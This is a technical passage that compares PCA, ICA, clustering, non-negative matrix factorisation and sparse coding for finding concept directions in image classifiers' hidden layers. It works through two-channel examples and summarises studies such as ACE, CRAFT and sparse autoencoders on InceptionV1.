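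The reason is easiest to see after whitening. Suppose two sets of independent sources, s and t, both explain the whitened data z. Each is a rotation of z, so t = Us for some rotation U. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent, any variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. A non-Gaussian source can therefore appear in only one entry of t, so its column of U has a single non-zero entry. If only one source is Gaussian, its column must be perpendicular to all the others, so it too has a single non-zero entry. U can therefore only reorder the sources and change their signs.

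The argument fails with two Gaussian sources. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so every rotation of the pair has the same density. But Wang and Seigal cite a result that the writing directions of the non-Gaussian sources remain unique however many Gaussian sources there are, so a layer could contain a lot of Gaussian noise and its concepts could still be recoverable.

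ICA does not determine the order, sign or scale of its components, because a change in the scores can always cancel a change in A. The numbering of independent components is therefore arbitrary, whereas the first principal component always has the largest variance. Analysts can still rank independent components, for instance by the variance each contributes, which is the squared length of its writing direction if the scores have variance one. They can also choose each component's sign so that the longer tail of its scores is positive, which often makes the component easier to label.

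When a network stores more concepts than it has channels, standard ICA cannot find them all, because it returns at most one component per channel. Wang and Seigal prove that the data can still determine the writing directions in many such cases, but no linear map can recover all the scores.

A more basic limitation is that the theorem guarantees only that a set of independent sources is unique if it exists. Nothing in a classifier's training ensures that one exists, and FastICA returns directions either way. When there is no such set, Hyvärinen and Oja describe the results as projection pursuit directions, along which the data look least Gaussian. These may still be worth examining, but the theorem gives no reason to regard them as the layer's true components.

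Uniqueness does not always require full independence. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) proves it under a weaker condition, pairwise mean independence, in which knowing one score doesn't change the expected value of another but may change its spread. This suits image data better, since a high-contrast patch could make many scores larger in magnitude at once without favouring either sign. The proof also has a more complicated requirement, that the distribution be "sufficiently general". The example with four points shows why mean independence alone is not enough: both the original axes and the axes at 45° satisfy it. When concepts' scores depend on one another in groups, independent subspace analysis looks for each group's subspace instead.

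### The same subspace with different axes

Analysts often keep only the first k principal components before running ICA. Let Vₖ hold these components and Λₖ their eigenvalues. The whitened vector is now

z = Λₖ^(−1/2) Vₖᵀx

ICA finds k perpendicular unit vectors in this smaller space. If Q is the k × k table with those vectors as columns, the table of writing directions is

D = VₖΛₖ^(1/2)Q

Both Λₖ^(1/2) and Q are invertible, so multiplying Vₖ by them doesn't change the span of its columns. The columns of D therefore span the same k-dimensional subspace as the first k principal components, and so do the reading directions, VₖΛₖ^(−1/2)Q.

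The reconstructions are also identical. The ICA scores are QᵀΛₖ^(−1/2)Vₖᵀx, and multiplying them by D gives

VₖΛₖ^(1/2)QQᵀΛₖ^(−1/2)Vₖᵀx = VₖVₖᵀx

which is the PCA reconstruction. It follows that no test that uses all k components together, such as the reconstruction error or the classifier's accuracy on the reconstructed activations, can favour one method over the other. A fair comparison has to look at components one at a time or in small groups.

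The two methods also lose the same information, since neither can distinguish activations that differ only in directions that the truncation removed. This is a particular problem for rare concepts. An on-off concept with a strength of one has a variance of 0.25 if it appears in half the patches, but only 0.0099 if it appears in 1% of them. The rare concept would need to be about five times as strong to match the variance of the common one. Its scores are far more non-Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of 95, but PCA may discard it before ICA can find it.

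Keeping every component also has risks. Whitening divides each score by its standard deviation, so it amplifies directions that contain mostly noise. Hyvärinen and Oja recommend discarding the components with the smallest eigenvalues, both to reduce noise and to prevent overlearning, in which ICA fits chance patterns in the sample. In the extreme case of 1,000 images and 999 whitened dimensions, every image has a direction along which, before rescaling, it scores 999 and all the others score −1. These scores have such high kurtosis that ICA could return directions that each single out one image instead of a concept.

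ICA solutions are also not nested as PCA solutions are. Keeping one more principal component gives ICA another dimension to rotate through, which may change all of its components. An analyst should therefore check whether a component still appears when k, the number of principal components kept, changes.

Whether PCA and ICA share a subspace depends on the order of the steps. If someone whitens all the dimensions, runs ICA and only then keeps the k least Gaussian components, the subspace may differ considerably from the one PCA selects. Reconstruction error can then differ between the methods, but by the Eckart–Young theorem ICA's error can't be lower than PCA's.

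### Edges from natural images

The best-known precedent for finding visual features with ICA used pixels rather than hidden layers. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, took 17,595 greyscale patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar subjects. Each patch is a point in 144-dimensional space, and they kept all 144 dimensions.

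They compared three ways of producing uncorrelated scores. Each reading direction is a pattern of 12 by 12 pixels, which vision researchers call a filter. The PCA filters were waves that covered the whole patch, from coarse to fine. A symmetrical form of whitening gave filters centred on single pixels. Most of the ICA filters were small edge detectors, each with its own position and orientation. These detectors resembled the responses of simple cells, a type of neuron in the visual cortex.

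With the scores rescaled to variance one, all three sets differ only by rotations, but their excess kurtosis averaged 10.04 for ICA, 4.5 for symmetrical whitening and 3.74 for PCA. The joint distribution of pairs of ICA scores also came closest to what independence would predict. The ICA algorithm, which predates FastICA, maximises the entropy of the outputs after passing them through an S-shaped function. High kurtosis is expected because the algorithm assumes heavy-tailed sources. But it has no built-in information about edges, positions or orientations, so these must come from the statistics of the photographs.

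The choice between reading and writing directions can also make a large difference. In this experiment, the ICA filters, which are the reading directions, are localised, but the corresponding writing directions are edges that extend across the patch.

Truncation would have affected these results. Bell and Sejnowski point out that sharp edges contain many fine-grained components of low amplitude, which a variance cut-off removes first. *Sub-Optimality of the Early Visual System Explained Through Biologically Plausible Plasticity* describes a later model of vision that keeps about 150 principal components before running FastICA, and notes that dropping the rest blurs the input by filtering out fine detail. ICA can still find edges in such data, but it can't recover the missing detail.

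ICA can find recognisable filters even if its statistical description of the data is not much better than PCA's. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, agree that ICA yields oriented filters and PCA does not. But they report that earlier estimates of how much more redundancy ICA removes from natural images ranged from an insignificant amount to an extra gain of over 100%.

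Edges suit ICA because a weighted sum of pixels is enough to detect one. Bell and Sejnowski expected that recognising an object despite changes in position, size or lighting would require nonlinear methods. A classifier's hidden layers apply nonlinear steps of this kind, so a linear method such as ICA might find more complex concepts in their activations than in pixels.

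## A worked example, and cases where each method fails

A layer with only two channels is small enough to analyse by hand. Suppose that it represents two concepts, stripes and lettering. Each is either present or absent, appears in 10% of patches, and occurs independently of the other. The writing direction is (1, 0) for stripes and (0.6, 0.8) for lettering, so the two are 53° apart. Let s₁ and s₂ be the strengths of stripes and lettering, centred and scaled to variance one. A strength is then 3 where the concept is present and −1/3 where it is absent, and a centred activation is

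x₁ = s₁ + 0.6s₂, x₂ = 0.8s₂

### What PCA and ICA return

Channel 1 has a variance of 1 + 0.6² = 1.36, channel 2 has a variance of 0.8² = 0.64, and their covariance is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48:

Σₓ = [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]]

Multiplying this matrix by (2, 1) gives (3.2, 1.6), which is the same vector stretched by 1.6. Multiplying it by (1, −2) gives (0.4, −0.8), a stretch of 0.4. The principal components are therefore (2, 1)/√5 and (1, −2)/√5, with variances of 1.6 and 0.4. Neither is a writing direction. Their scores are

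y₁ = (2/√5)(s₁ + s₂), y₂ = (1/√5)(s₁ − s₂)

PCA has found one direction for both concepts together and another for one concept against the other. More generally, whenever two uncorrelated concepts have equal variance, and their writing directions are equally long and less than 90° apart, the first principal component points exactly halfway between those directions.

The sources are independent and non-Gaussian, so by Comon's theorem ICA can recover both writing directions, up to order, sign and scale. Solving the two equations for s₁ and s₂ gives the reading directions:

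s₁ = x₁ − 0.75x₂, s₂ = 1.25x₂

There are only four kinds of patch:

| Patch contains | Share of patches | Activation | PCA scores | ICA scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | (−0.53, −0.27) | −0.60, 0 | −0.33, −0.33 |
| Stripes only | 9% | (2.80, −0.27) | 2.39, 1.49 | 3, −0.33 |
| Lettering only | 9% | (1.47, 2.40) | 2.39, −1.49 | −0.33, 3 |
| Both | 1% | (4.80, 2.40) | 5.37, 0 | 3, 3 |

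An analyst who looked at the top patches for the first principal component would see striped lettering, followed by an even mix of patches with only stripes and patches with only lettering. The second component has stripes at one end and lettering at the other, but it scores patches with both concepts and patches with neither at zero. The first component accounts for 80% of the variance. If the analyst kept only that component before running ICA, the data would have one dimension, leaving nothing to rotate, and ICA would return the same blend.

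The excess kurtosis is about 5.1 for each concept but half that, about 2.6, for each PCA score, because the PCA scores are even mixtures of the two strengths. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) gives a formula that provides an independent check. If a score takes the values a and −a with probability p each and is otherwise zero, its excess kurtosis is (1 − 6p)/(2p). The second PCA score has this form with p = 0.09, so the formula also gives about 2.6.

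An even mixture has the lowest excess kurtosis of any direction in the whitened data, so the principal components in this example are the worst possible axes by ICA's standard. A kurtosis-based FastICA search that started exactly on one of them would stay there, because the two weights would remain equal at every update. If it started slightly to either side, it would converge to one of the concepts.

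### Why reading and writing directions differ

Stripes change only channel 1, yet their reading direction, (1, −0.75), has a large negative weight on channel 2. This weight cancels the effect of lettering, which adds 0.6 to channel 1 and 0.8 to channel 2 for each unit of strength. Since 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0, lettering doesn't change the score for stripes.

Confusing the two directions causes errors in both detecting and inserting stripes. Someone who used the writing direction (1, 0) to detect stripes would measure s₁ + 0.6s₂, so lettering would register as stripes at 60% strength. Someone who added the reading direction (1, −0.75) to an activation to insert stripes would strengthen stripes by 1.56 and weaken lettering by 0.94. If the classifier's output then changed, it would be unclear which concept was responsible.

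A linear classifier can even give more weight to a channel that carries none of the concept than to one that does. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ only in channel 1, but the best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1 because the noise in the two channels is correlated. Using both channels raises the correlation with the class label from 0.83 to 0.92.

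In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) map how much a concept contributes to a vision network's prediction at each position. They multiply a quantity that depends on the concept's writing direction by one that depends on its reading direction, so neither direction is enough alone.

Multiplying the reading direction for stripes by the covariance matrix gives back the writing direction:

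Σₓ(1, −0.75) = (1.36 − 0.36, 0.48 − 0.48) = (1, 0)

Using labels would give the same two vectors. The average activation of patches with stripes differs from that of patches without them by (3.33, 0), which lies along the writing direction. Pahde and colleagues show that their covariance-based concept vector reduces to this difference of averages when labels are yes or no. A linear classifier that separates the two groups with the widest possible margin has weights proportional to (1, −0.75), the reading direction. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) connects the two vectors through a family of intermediate ones with a single adjustable parameter. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, results improved steadily as the vector moved closer to the difference of averages, though the goal there was to specify a concept rather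 than detect one.

### Orthogonal concepts with unequal variances

PCA succeeds if the concepts happen to lie along its axes. Suppose the writing directions are (2, 1)/√5 for stripes and (1, −2)/√5 for lettering, and the strengths have variances of 1.6 and 0.4. The covariance matrix is then the one above, so PCA returns the same two components, but this time they are the concepts' writing directions.

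The covariance matrix can't distinguish this case from the original one, but the shape of the score distributions can. The excess kurtosis along the principal components is 5.1 here, compared with 2.6 in the original case. ICA also recovers the concepts, so PCA is no more accurate than ICA when the concept strengths are independent and non-Gaussian.

PCA has the advantage of assuming less about how the concepts are distributed. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) prove that PCA recovers concepts that are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent, whatever their distribution, if their writing directions are orthogonal and their variances differ. Leemann and colleagues consider orthogonal directions rather unlikely in practice.

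When the writing directions are nearly perpendicular and the variances are far apart, PCA's error is limited and falls mostly on the concept with less variance. For example, if the directions are 80° apart and one concept has four times the variance of the other, the first principal component is only 3° from the stronger concept's direction. The second component has to be perpendicular to the first, so it is 13° from the weaker concept's direction.

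### Orthogonal concepts with equal variances

Now let stripes and lettering have orthogonal writing directions, say (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), and variance one each. The covariance matrix is the identity, so every direction has the same variance and PCA's axes are arbitrary. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (2014) also has an example in which PCA fails to recover the sources even though they are orthogonal.

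More data don't help, because the angle depends on the ratio of the chance covariance to the chance difference between the variances, and both shrink at the same rate. Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023) point out in *σ-PCA* that rerunning the software on the same table may well return the same axes. Getting the same axes from the same table is therefore no evidence that they are correct.

ICA can find the concepts here because the excess kurtosis is 5.1 along each concept and 2.6 halfway between them. Kanavati and colleagues illustrate the difference between PCA and ICA with a rectangle and a square. The rectangle's sides have different lengths, so PCA can line it up with the axes using variance alone. The square has the same variance in every direction, so PCA can't line it up, but ICA can use its corners to do so.

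PCA's axes can also be stable but wrong when the concepts have equal variances. If the two writing directions are 80° apart instead of 90°, the principal components have variances of 1.17 and 0.83. With a large sample, that gap is enough to determine the axes reliably, but the first component is 40° away from both concepts.

### Gaussian strengths

If the writing directions are again (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), but both strengths have a Gaussian distribution, then the directions (1.17, 0.41) and (0, 0.69) would produce the same distribution of activations. This is because rotation doesn't change the joint distribution of the strengths. Among the shapes that Kanavati and colleagues use, this distribution corresponds to the circle, which has no corners. A texture's strength might be distributed this way if the texture is present to some degree everywhere and the analyst averages its strength over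 many positions.

PCA still returns (2, 1)/√5 and (1, −2)/√5, which are wrong here too. FastICA may converge, but the axes it returns depend on sampling noise. With 10,000 Gaussian scores, the excess kurtosis along a given direction typically differs from zero by about 0.05, so a value that small is not grounds for naming the component. PCA can do better than ICA only when the writing directions are orthogonal and the variances differ, because then variance alone identifies the axes.

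### Correlated concepts

Many pairs of visual concepts occur together. Suppose the two concepts are wheels and cars instead of stripes and lettering. Each is still present in 10% of patches, but their strengths now have a correlation of 0.5, so wheels appear in 55% of the patches that contain a car. With the original writing directions, the covariance matrix is [[1.96, 0.88], [0.88, 0.64]]. PCA returns the same axes as before, now with variances of 2.4 and 0.2.

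ICA's scores are uncorrelated by construction, so they can't both match strengths that correlate at 0.5. At best, one score could match "wheels" while the other measured the part of "car" that wheels don't predict. In this example, ICA recovers neither strength. The excess kurtosis is 5.1 for each true strength, 5.4 for their sum and 8.1 for their difference. The sum and difference are uncorrelated and have the largest total kurtosis of any uncorrelated pair of scores, so ICA returns them. These are also PCA's axes, "wheels and car together" and "one without the other". ICA with the log-cosh contrast gives the same pair.

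A mild correlation does less harm. At a correlation of 0.2, a version of ICA that maximises total kurtosis returns writing directions that are each about 4° off. It switches to sums and differences at about 0.3, although that threshold is specific to on–off concepts that appear in 10% of patches.

ICA can miss correlations between sources even when it doesn't explicitly require uncorrelated scores. Sasaki, Gutmann and colleagues (2015), in *Simultaneous Estimation of Non-Gaussian Components and their Correlation Structure*, ran a version of ICA without that requirement on artificial sources that correlated at 0.499, and the estimated scores correlated at only 0.01. Their own method, which models the correlation explicitly, returned scores that correlated at 0.472. An analyst therefore can't use the correlations between ICA scores to find out which concepts occur together.

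Some extensions of ICA allow dependent sources, but not all of them cover this case. *Non-Independent Components Analysis* (Mesters and Zwiernik, 2022) replaces independence with restrictions on higher-order averages, which can allow sources whose variances rise and fall together. *Beyond independent component analysis* assumes pairwise mean independence, which still implies that the sources are uncorrelated and so excludes wheels and cars.

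Leemann and colleagues observed the problem in a trained convolutional classifier whose last hidden layer had six dimensions, using synthetic pictures of coloured shapes. Their score runs from zero to one and measures how closely each recovered component corresponds to a single true factor, such as the colour of the floor. When the factors varied independently, ICA scored 0.65 and PCA scored 0.34. When the researchers made the colours of the floor and the background vary together, ICA fell to 0.31 and PCA scored 0.37. At the strongest correlation they tried, ICA rose to 0.41, which they attribute to the two colours behaving almost like one factor.

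Leemann and colleagues also propose a method that looks for concepts affecting separate regions of the picture and assumes nothing about how the concepts' strengths are distributed. It scored 0.39, compared with 0.31 for ICA, and was only slightly better than PCA. The pictures are much simpler than photographs, but their true factors are known, which is rare for a real dataset.

If labels are available, the difference of averages also changes. For wheels it is now proportional to (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.3, 0.4), which is 17° from the true writing direction, towards "car". The widest-margin classifier still has weights proportional to (1, −0.75), provided the sample includes some wheels without cars and some cars without wheels.

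### Three concepts in two channels

Suppose the layer stores three independent concepts in its two channels, with writing directions at 0°, 60° and 120°. PCA and standard ICA each return at most two directions, so neither can recover all three.

With equal variances, neither method has a basis for choosing any of the three concept directions. The variance is the same in every direction, and so is the excess kurtosis, which is half that of a single concept, or again 2.6 at 10% presence. The data are clearly non-Gaussian, but a kurtosis-based search has no maximum to find.

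The whole distribution contains more information than its kurtosis. According to a result that Wang and Seigal cite, if none of the sources is Gaussian, the data determine every writing direction as long as no two are parallel. This can fail if even one source is Gaussian. In their example, the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the source along (1, 1) is Gaussian. A Gaussian source along (1, 2) can produce the same distribution if the distributions of the other two sources change to compensate. Having many channels makes this less of a problem. For a typical arrangement of directions in a 512-channel layer, up to 130,816 are identifiable even with one Gaussian source.

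That result assumes unlimited data. Xiao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate*, study evenly spaced directions in two channels and assume that the analyst knows everything except how far the whole set is rotated. For ten sources with an excess kurtosis of four, the directions are 18° apart, and finding the rotation to within 4.5° at least 75% of the time takes at least about 60 million observations. If the required accuracy is a fixed fraction of the spacing, the number of observations needed grows exponentially with the number of sources. Even spacing in two channels is a hard case, so these figures don't transfer to wide layers, but they show that a uniqueness theorem is little help in judging how much data is enough.

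Knowing all the writing directions would not be enough to tell which concepts are present. The vectors at 0° and 120° add up to the vector at 60°, so a patch containing those two concepts at equal strength has the same activation as a patch containing only the third. Choosing between the two explanations requires a further assumption, such as that few concepts are active at once. The problem may be common. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that network activations probably contain more features than dimensions, and that the features may not be independent.

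### What each method assumes

The table lists conditions under which each method recovers the concepts' writing directions, given enough data. It is based on Leemann and colleagues' two theorems on concept directions, which also assume that the layer represents the concepts linearly.

| Property of the concepts | PCA needs | ICA needs |
|---|---|---|
| Writing directions | At right angles to each other | None a linear combination of the others |
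| Variances | All different, none zero | None zero |
| Relation between strengths | Uncorrelated | Independent |
| Distribution of strengths | Any with finite variance | At most one Gaussian |
| Number of concepts | No more than the number of channels | No more than the number of channels |

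## Clusters, non-negative parts and sparse codes

A visual concept is either absent from a patch or present to some positive degree, and most concepts are absent from most patches. PCA uses neither fact, and ICA uses them only indirectly, through the shape of the score distributions. Other methods build these facts into the approximation A ≈ UVᵀ by allowing each activation only one component, forbidding negative numbers, or penalising non-zero scores.

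The two-channel example of stripes and lettering shows how these constraints differ. This time, the activations are uncentred and each concept's strength is either zero or one. A patch's activation is (0, 0) if it contains neither concept, (1, 0) if it contains only stripes, (0.6, 0.8) if only lettering, and (1.6, 0.8) if both. As before, these four kinds of patch make up 81%, 9%, 9% and 1% of the total.

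### One cluster per activation

K-means clustering represents each activation by the nearest of k centres, chosen to minimise the total squared distance between activations and their centres. The usual algorithm starts from k guessed centres. It assigns every activation to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its activations, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Neither step can increase this total, but different starting guesses may lead to different results.

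The k-means centres span at most k dimensions, so by the Eckart–Young theorem k-means can't reconstruct a table better than that table's k leading singular directions do. Unlike those directions, the centres don't have to be perpendicular. The on–off scores are usually far from Gaussian, like the ones ICA is designed to find, but they are never independent, because belonging to one cluster rules out belonging to any other.

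This is a problem when concepts combine. With four centres, k-means returns one for each kind of patch in the example, so striped lettering counts as a separate concept. With three centres, k-means assigns the patches that contain both concepts to either the stripes or the lettering, which turns that cluster's centre about 4° towards the other concept. The error is small here only because the two concepts rarely occur together.

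Ghorbani and colleagues use k-means in ACE (automated concept-based explanation), the label-free method that picked out basketball jerseys. They take 50 images of a class and cut each into 15, 50 and then 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. They resize every segment to the network's input size, cluster the activations, and discard segments that lie far from their cluster's centre. When 30 people chose between four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class, they picked the concept 95.6% of the time. On average, 56% of them used the same word or a synonym to describe a concept.

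*Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, a 2022 paper, criticizes ACE for segmenting the image without using the network, so a segment may not be something the network processes as a whole. The filling around each segment can also distort the activations. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) adds that discarding outliers may lose information.

### Non-negative parts

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires U and V to have no negative entries, so an activation can combine several concepts only by adding them. Finding the best U and V together is hard, but finding one with the other fixed is a convex problem with no false minima. The usual algorithm therefore alternates between them until the error stops falling. The result is a local minimum and may not be the best solution. To score a new image, the analyst keeps V fixed and solves for the scores.

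NMF lies between PCA and k-means. Without its sign constraint, its best solution spans the leading singular directions. If we keep the sign constraint and also make the columns of U perpendicular, each activation can have at most one non-zero score, because products of non-negative numbers can't cancel. NMF then becomes a form of clustering. It also needs uncentred activations, so unlike PCA, it keeps a concept that appears in every image.

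The sign constraint doesn't always determine the directions. In the example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) reconstruct every patch perfectly, but the two channels, (1, 0) and (0, 1), do too, because lettering is 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second. Any second direction between 53° and 90° from the first also works. ICA can distinguish these solutions because only one has independent scores. NMF also can't return two directions more than 90° apart, since the dot product of two non-negative vectors is never negative.

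Zhang, Madumal and colleagues applied NMF to image classifiers in 2021 with ICE (invertible concept-based explanation). According to Fel and colleagues, ICE factorises the activations before averaging over positions, so it can locate each concept in the image. Fel, Picard and colleagues object that ICE treats grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as different concepts. That would be true if each image were one long vector, but if each position has its own row in the table of activations, grass can have the same direction everywhere.

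Their own method, CRAFT (concept recursive activation factorization), uses random rectangular crops, which need no filling. It collects images that the network assigns to a class, including misclassified ones, averages each crop's activations over positions, and applies NMF to the averages. If a concept is hard to understand, the analyst takes the 10% of crops with the highest scores for it and factorises their activations at an earlier layer.

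Fel, Picard and colleagues tested this second step by asking people to find the odd one out among five crops. For the original concepts, 36 machine-learning experts were right 70.2% of the time and 37 non-experts 61.1%. For the sub-concepts, the experts were right 74.8% of the time and the non-experts 67.0%, but only the non-experts' improvement was statistically significant.

They also measured whether explanations help people predict a network's decisions, with scores scaled so that people who received no explanation scored one. For telling huskies from wolves, CRAFT's concepts scored 1.38 and ACE's scored 1.15. For telling apart two species of fox, they scored 0.88 and 0.78, so people did worse with either set of concepts than with no explanation. CRAFT and ACE differ in how they cut up images as well as in the factorisation, so the experiment can't show how much of CRAFT's advantage comes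 from NMF. The paper mentions ICA as an alternative, but CRAFT uses NMF because it is fast and has a record of producing concepts that people understand.

### PCA, k-means and NMF on the same networks

Fel and colleagues made a more direct comparison, also in 2023. They applied PCA, k-means and NMF to the last hidden layer of three ImageNet classifiers, separately for each of ten classes, and averaged the results. They report using 16,000 images per class, presumably crops, since ImageNet has only about 1,300 training photographs per class.

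In the table, relative error is the size of the reconstruction error relative to the size of the activations. To measure instability, Fel and colleagues extracted components from different subsets of 1,000 images, matched them, and compared their directions. An instability of zero means the directions were identical.

| Measure | Network | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error | EfficientNetV2 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
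| Relative error | ResNet50 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Relative error | MobileNetV2 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Share of scores that are zero | EfficientNetV2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Share of scores that are zero | ResNet50 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Share of scores that are zero | MobileNetV2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Instability | EfficientNetV2 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Instability | ResNet50 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
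| Instability | MobileNetV2 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

PCA has the lowest error, as expected from the Eckart–Young theorem, but NMF comes close and is much more stable. K-means is the most stable and has the largest error. Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF is the best compromise. They also compared the methods on four successive blocks of ResNet50, and the last block generally gave the best results.

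Part of the difference in stability may come from measuring it with cosine similarity. Two unrelated vectors with entries drawn evenly between zero and one have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, whereas two unrelated PCA directions have a similarity near zero. K-means centres for one class also share that class's average activation, which PCA removes. PCA directions have arbitrary signs, which would have lowered their measured stability unless the matching ignored signs. Nearly equal eigenvalues are still a good reason to expect PCA directions to vary, but the real difference in stability is probably smaller than the one in the table.

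The table leaves out ICA, which appears in a separate comparison based on image similarity. If ICA used the same number of principal components as PCA, it would have the same reconstruction error, and its scores would also have almost no exact zeros. Its stability is harder to predict, because ICA can determine the axes where variances are equal but depends on finer details of the data.

### Sparsity as non-Gaussianity

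A score is sparse if it is zero for most activations and large for a few. Such a score has a sharp peak and a long tail, so it is also strongly non-Gaussian. Sparse coding looks for these scores directly, by choosing a dictionary V and scores s to minimise

‖x − Vs‖² + λ(|s₁| + |s₂| + …)

on average over the activations x. The columns of V have length one, and λ sets the price of a non-zero score. As with NMF, the algorithm can alternate between scores and dictionary.

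The same objective follows from a version of the ICA model in which the activations contain a little Gaussian noise. Each source has a density proportional to exp(−√2|s|), which has a sharp peak at zero and an excess kurtosis of three. The most probable scores for an activation then minimise the expression above, with a λ that depends on the amount of noise. If there is no noise and V is square and invertible, the scores are V⁻¹x, and choosing the V that makes the data most probable is a form of ICA.

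The penalty can select a dictionary where NMF left the choice open. In the example, the true writing directions, the channels and the principal components all reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the true directions have the lowest penalty. Their absolute scores add up to an average of 0.20 per patch, compared with 0.24 for the channels and 0.26 for the principal components.

Sparse coding doesn't require uncorrelated scores, so it can succeed where ICA fails. When wheels and cars had a correlation of 0.5, ICA returned their sum and difference. Sparse coding's average penalty is 0.20 for the true directions and 0.22 for the sum and difference, so the penalty favors keeping wheels and cars apart. This depends on knowing what activation corresponds to "neither concept", which is zero here but not in every layer. ICA has an advantage with common concepts, because a concept present in half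 of all patches isn't sparse but its scores are clearly non-Gaussian.

### A rotation towards one-hot scores

Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, combine a sparsity criterion with perpendicular directions. They reason that a patch showing a car isn't also sky or a plane, so only a few of many possible concept detectors should respond to it. Their method rotates the axes of activation space until the thresholded scores are nearly one-hot, with one score close to 1 and the rest close to 0.

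For each direction wᵢ, a detector turns the standardised score into a number yᵢ between zero and one, using a learned threshold and an S-shaped function. Dividing by the total gives shares qᵢ = yᵢ / (y₁ + y₂ + …), and the method minimises their entropy:

−(q₁ log₂ q₁ + q₂ log₂ q₂ + …)

The entropy is zero if a single detector responds and nine if 512 detectors respond equally. It can be low even when the detector with the largest share responds weakly, so a second term rewards strong responses. A third penalises detectors that respond to too few patches, and a fourth encourages a wide margin between positive and negative responses. Gradient descent adjusts the directions, starting from the channels.

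The directions are perpendicular in activation space, as in PCA, but the method chooses them by the shape of their scores, as in ICA. ICA also looks for a rotation, but only after whitening, so its final directions can meet at other angles. Doumanoglou and colleagues argue that detectors for independent concepts should be perpendicular, because otherwise some cars would also count as red. That argument is not convincing in general, because stripes and lettering are independent and their reading directions detect both perfectly despite being 127° apart. Doumanoglou and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover positively correlated concepts, such as "car" and "car door".

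*Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers* (Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens, 2024) compares the channels of a ResNet50 with rotated directions. Each direction was matched to the labelled concept it overlapped with most, and the overlaps were added up. The total was 90.8 for the channels and 124.7 for the rotated directions. When each concept was counted only once, the totals were 16.2 and 18.5, so most of the gain came from directions that detect the same concepts as other directions. The study doesn't compare the rotation with PCA or ICA, so it can't show whether the one-hot criterion is better than the criteria used by PCA and ICA.

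### More concepts than channels

ICA can find only as many directions as the layer has channels. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can store more concepts than that by giving them directions that aren't perpendicular. A single channel then responds to several unrelated patterns, and ICA can't recover all the concepts. A sparse code can have any number of directions.

Superposition works only if few concepts are active at once. Two random directions in a 512-channel layer typically have a dot product of about ±0.04. If we measure one concept by taking the dot product with its writing direction, another active concept of equal strength changes the result by about that much. Ten such concepts typically cause an error of about 0.14, which is tolerable, but 200 cause an error of more than 0.6.

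Detectors trained on labelled data give some indirect evidence that image classifiers have room for this many directions. Doumanoglou and colleagues trained linear detectors for 660 objects and parts in two layers with 512 channels each. The average angle between two detectors was 85.7° in ResNet18 and 88.2° in VGG16, although the closest pairs were only 45.5° and 57.7° apart. These detectors give directions for reading out concepts that people chose, so they don't prove that the networks store 660 separate concepts.

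A sparse penalty also supplies the assumption missing from the earlier case of three concepts in two channels. In that case, an activation at 60° could come from the second concept alone or from the first and third together. The penalty is half as large for the single concept, so sparse coding attributes the activation to the second concept. If the concepts are independent and each appears in 10% of patches, this is correct nine times out of ten.

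Solving for the best scores of every activation is slow. A sparse autoencoder instead trains a small network to produce the scores in one step. A common version computes

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢᵀx + cᵢ)

and rebuilds the activation as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

The vectors dᵢ are the writing directions. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the squared error plus λ times the sum of fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖. If the penalty left out the length ‖dᵢ‖, training could reduce it by making the scores tiny and the writing directions long, without increasing the squared error.

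The penalty makes scores too low. For a single concept of strength a with a unit writing direction, the best score is a − λ/2, and concepts weaker than λ/2 get a score of zero. The penalty may also lead a larger dictionary to include a separate entry for a common combination of concepts, much as k-means does. In the example of wheels and cars, adding a third direction for "wheels and car together" reduces the average penalty from 0.20 to 0.19.

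In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many directions as channels. Earlier researchers had found channels that detect curves at particular orientations, but some orientations had no channel. Some of the new directions matched the known channels, and others responded to the missing orientations. One channel had puzzled researchers because it responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two single-curve directions and one double-curve direction. The double-curve direction weakened as Gorton increased λ, which suggests that it was an artifact of the method.

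These are selected examples, and Gorton describes the work as a very early report. InceptionV1 divides some layers into parallel branches, and in two of the five layers Gorton trained on only one branch. Later experiments showed that many features are spread across branches, so training on one branch missed some of the superposition. Gorton didn't run ICA, which might also have split the double-curve channel.

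### Do people find the directions clearer than channels?

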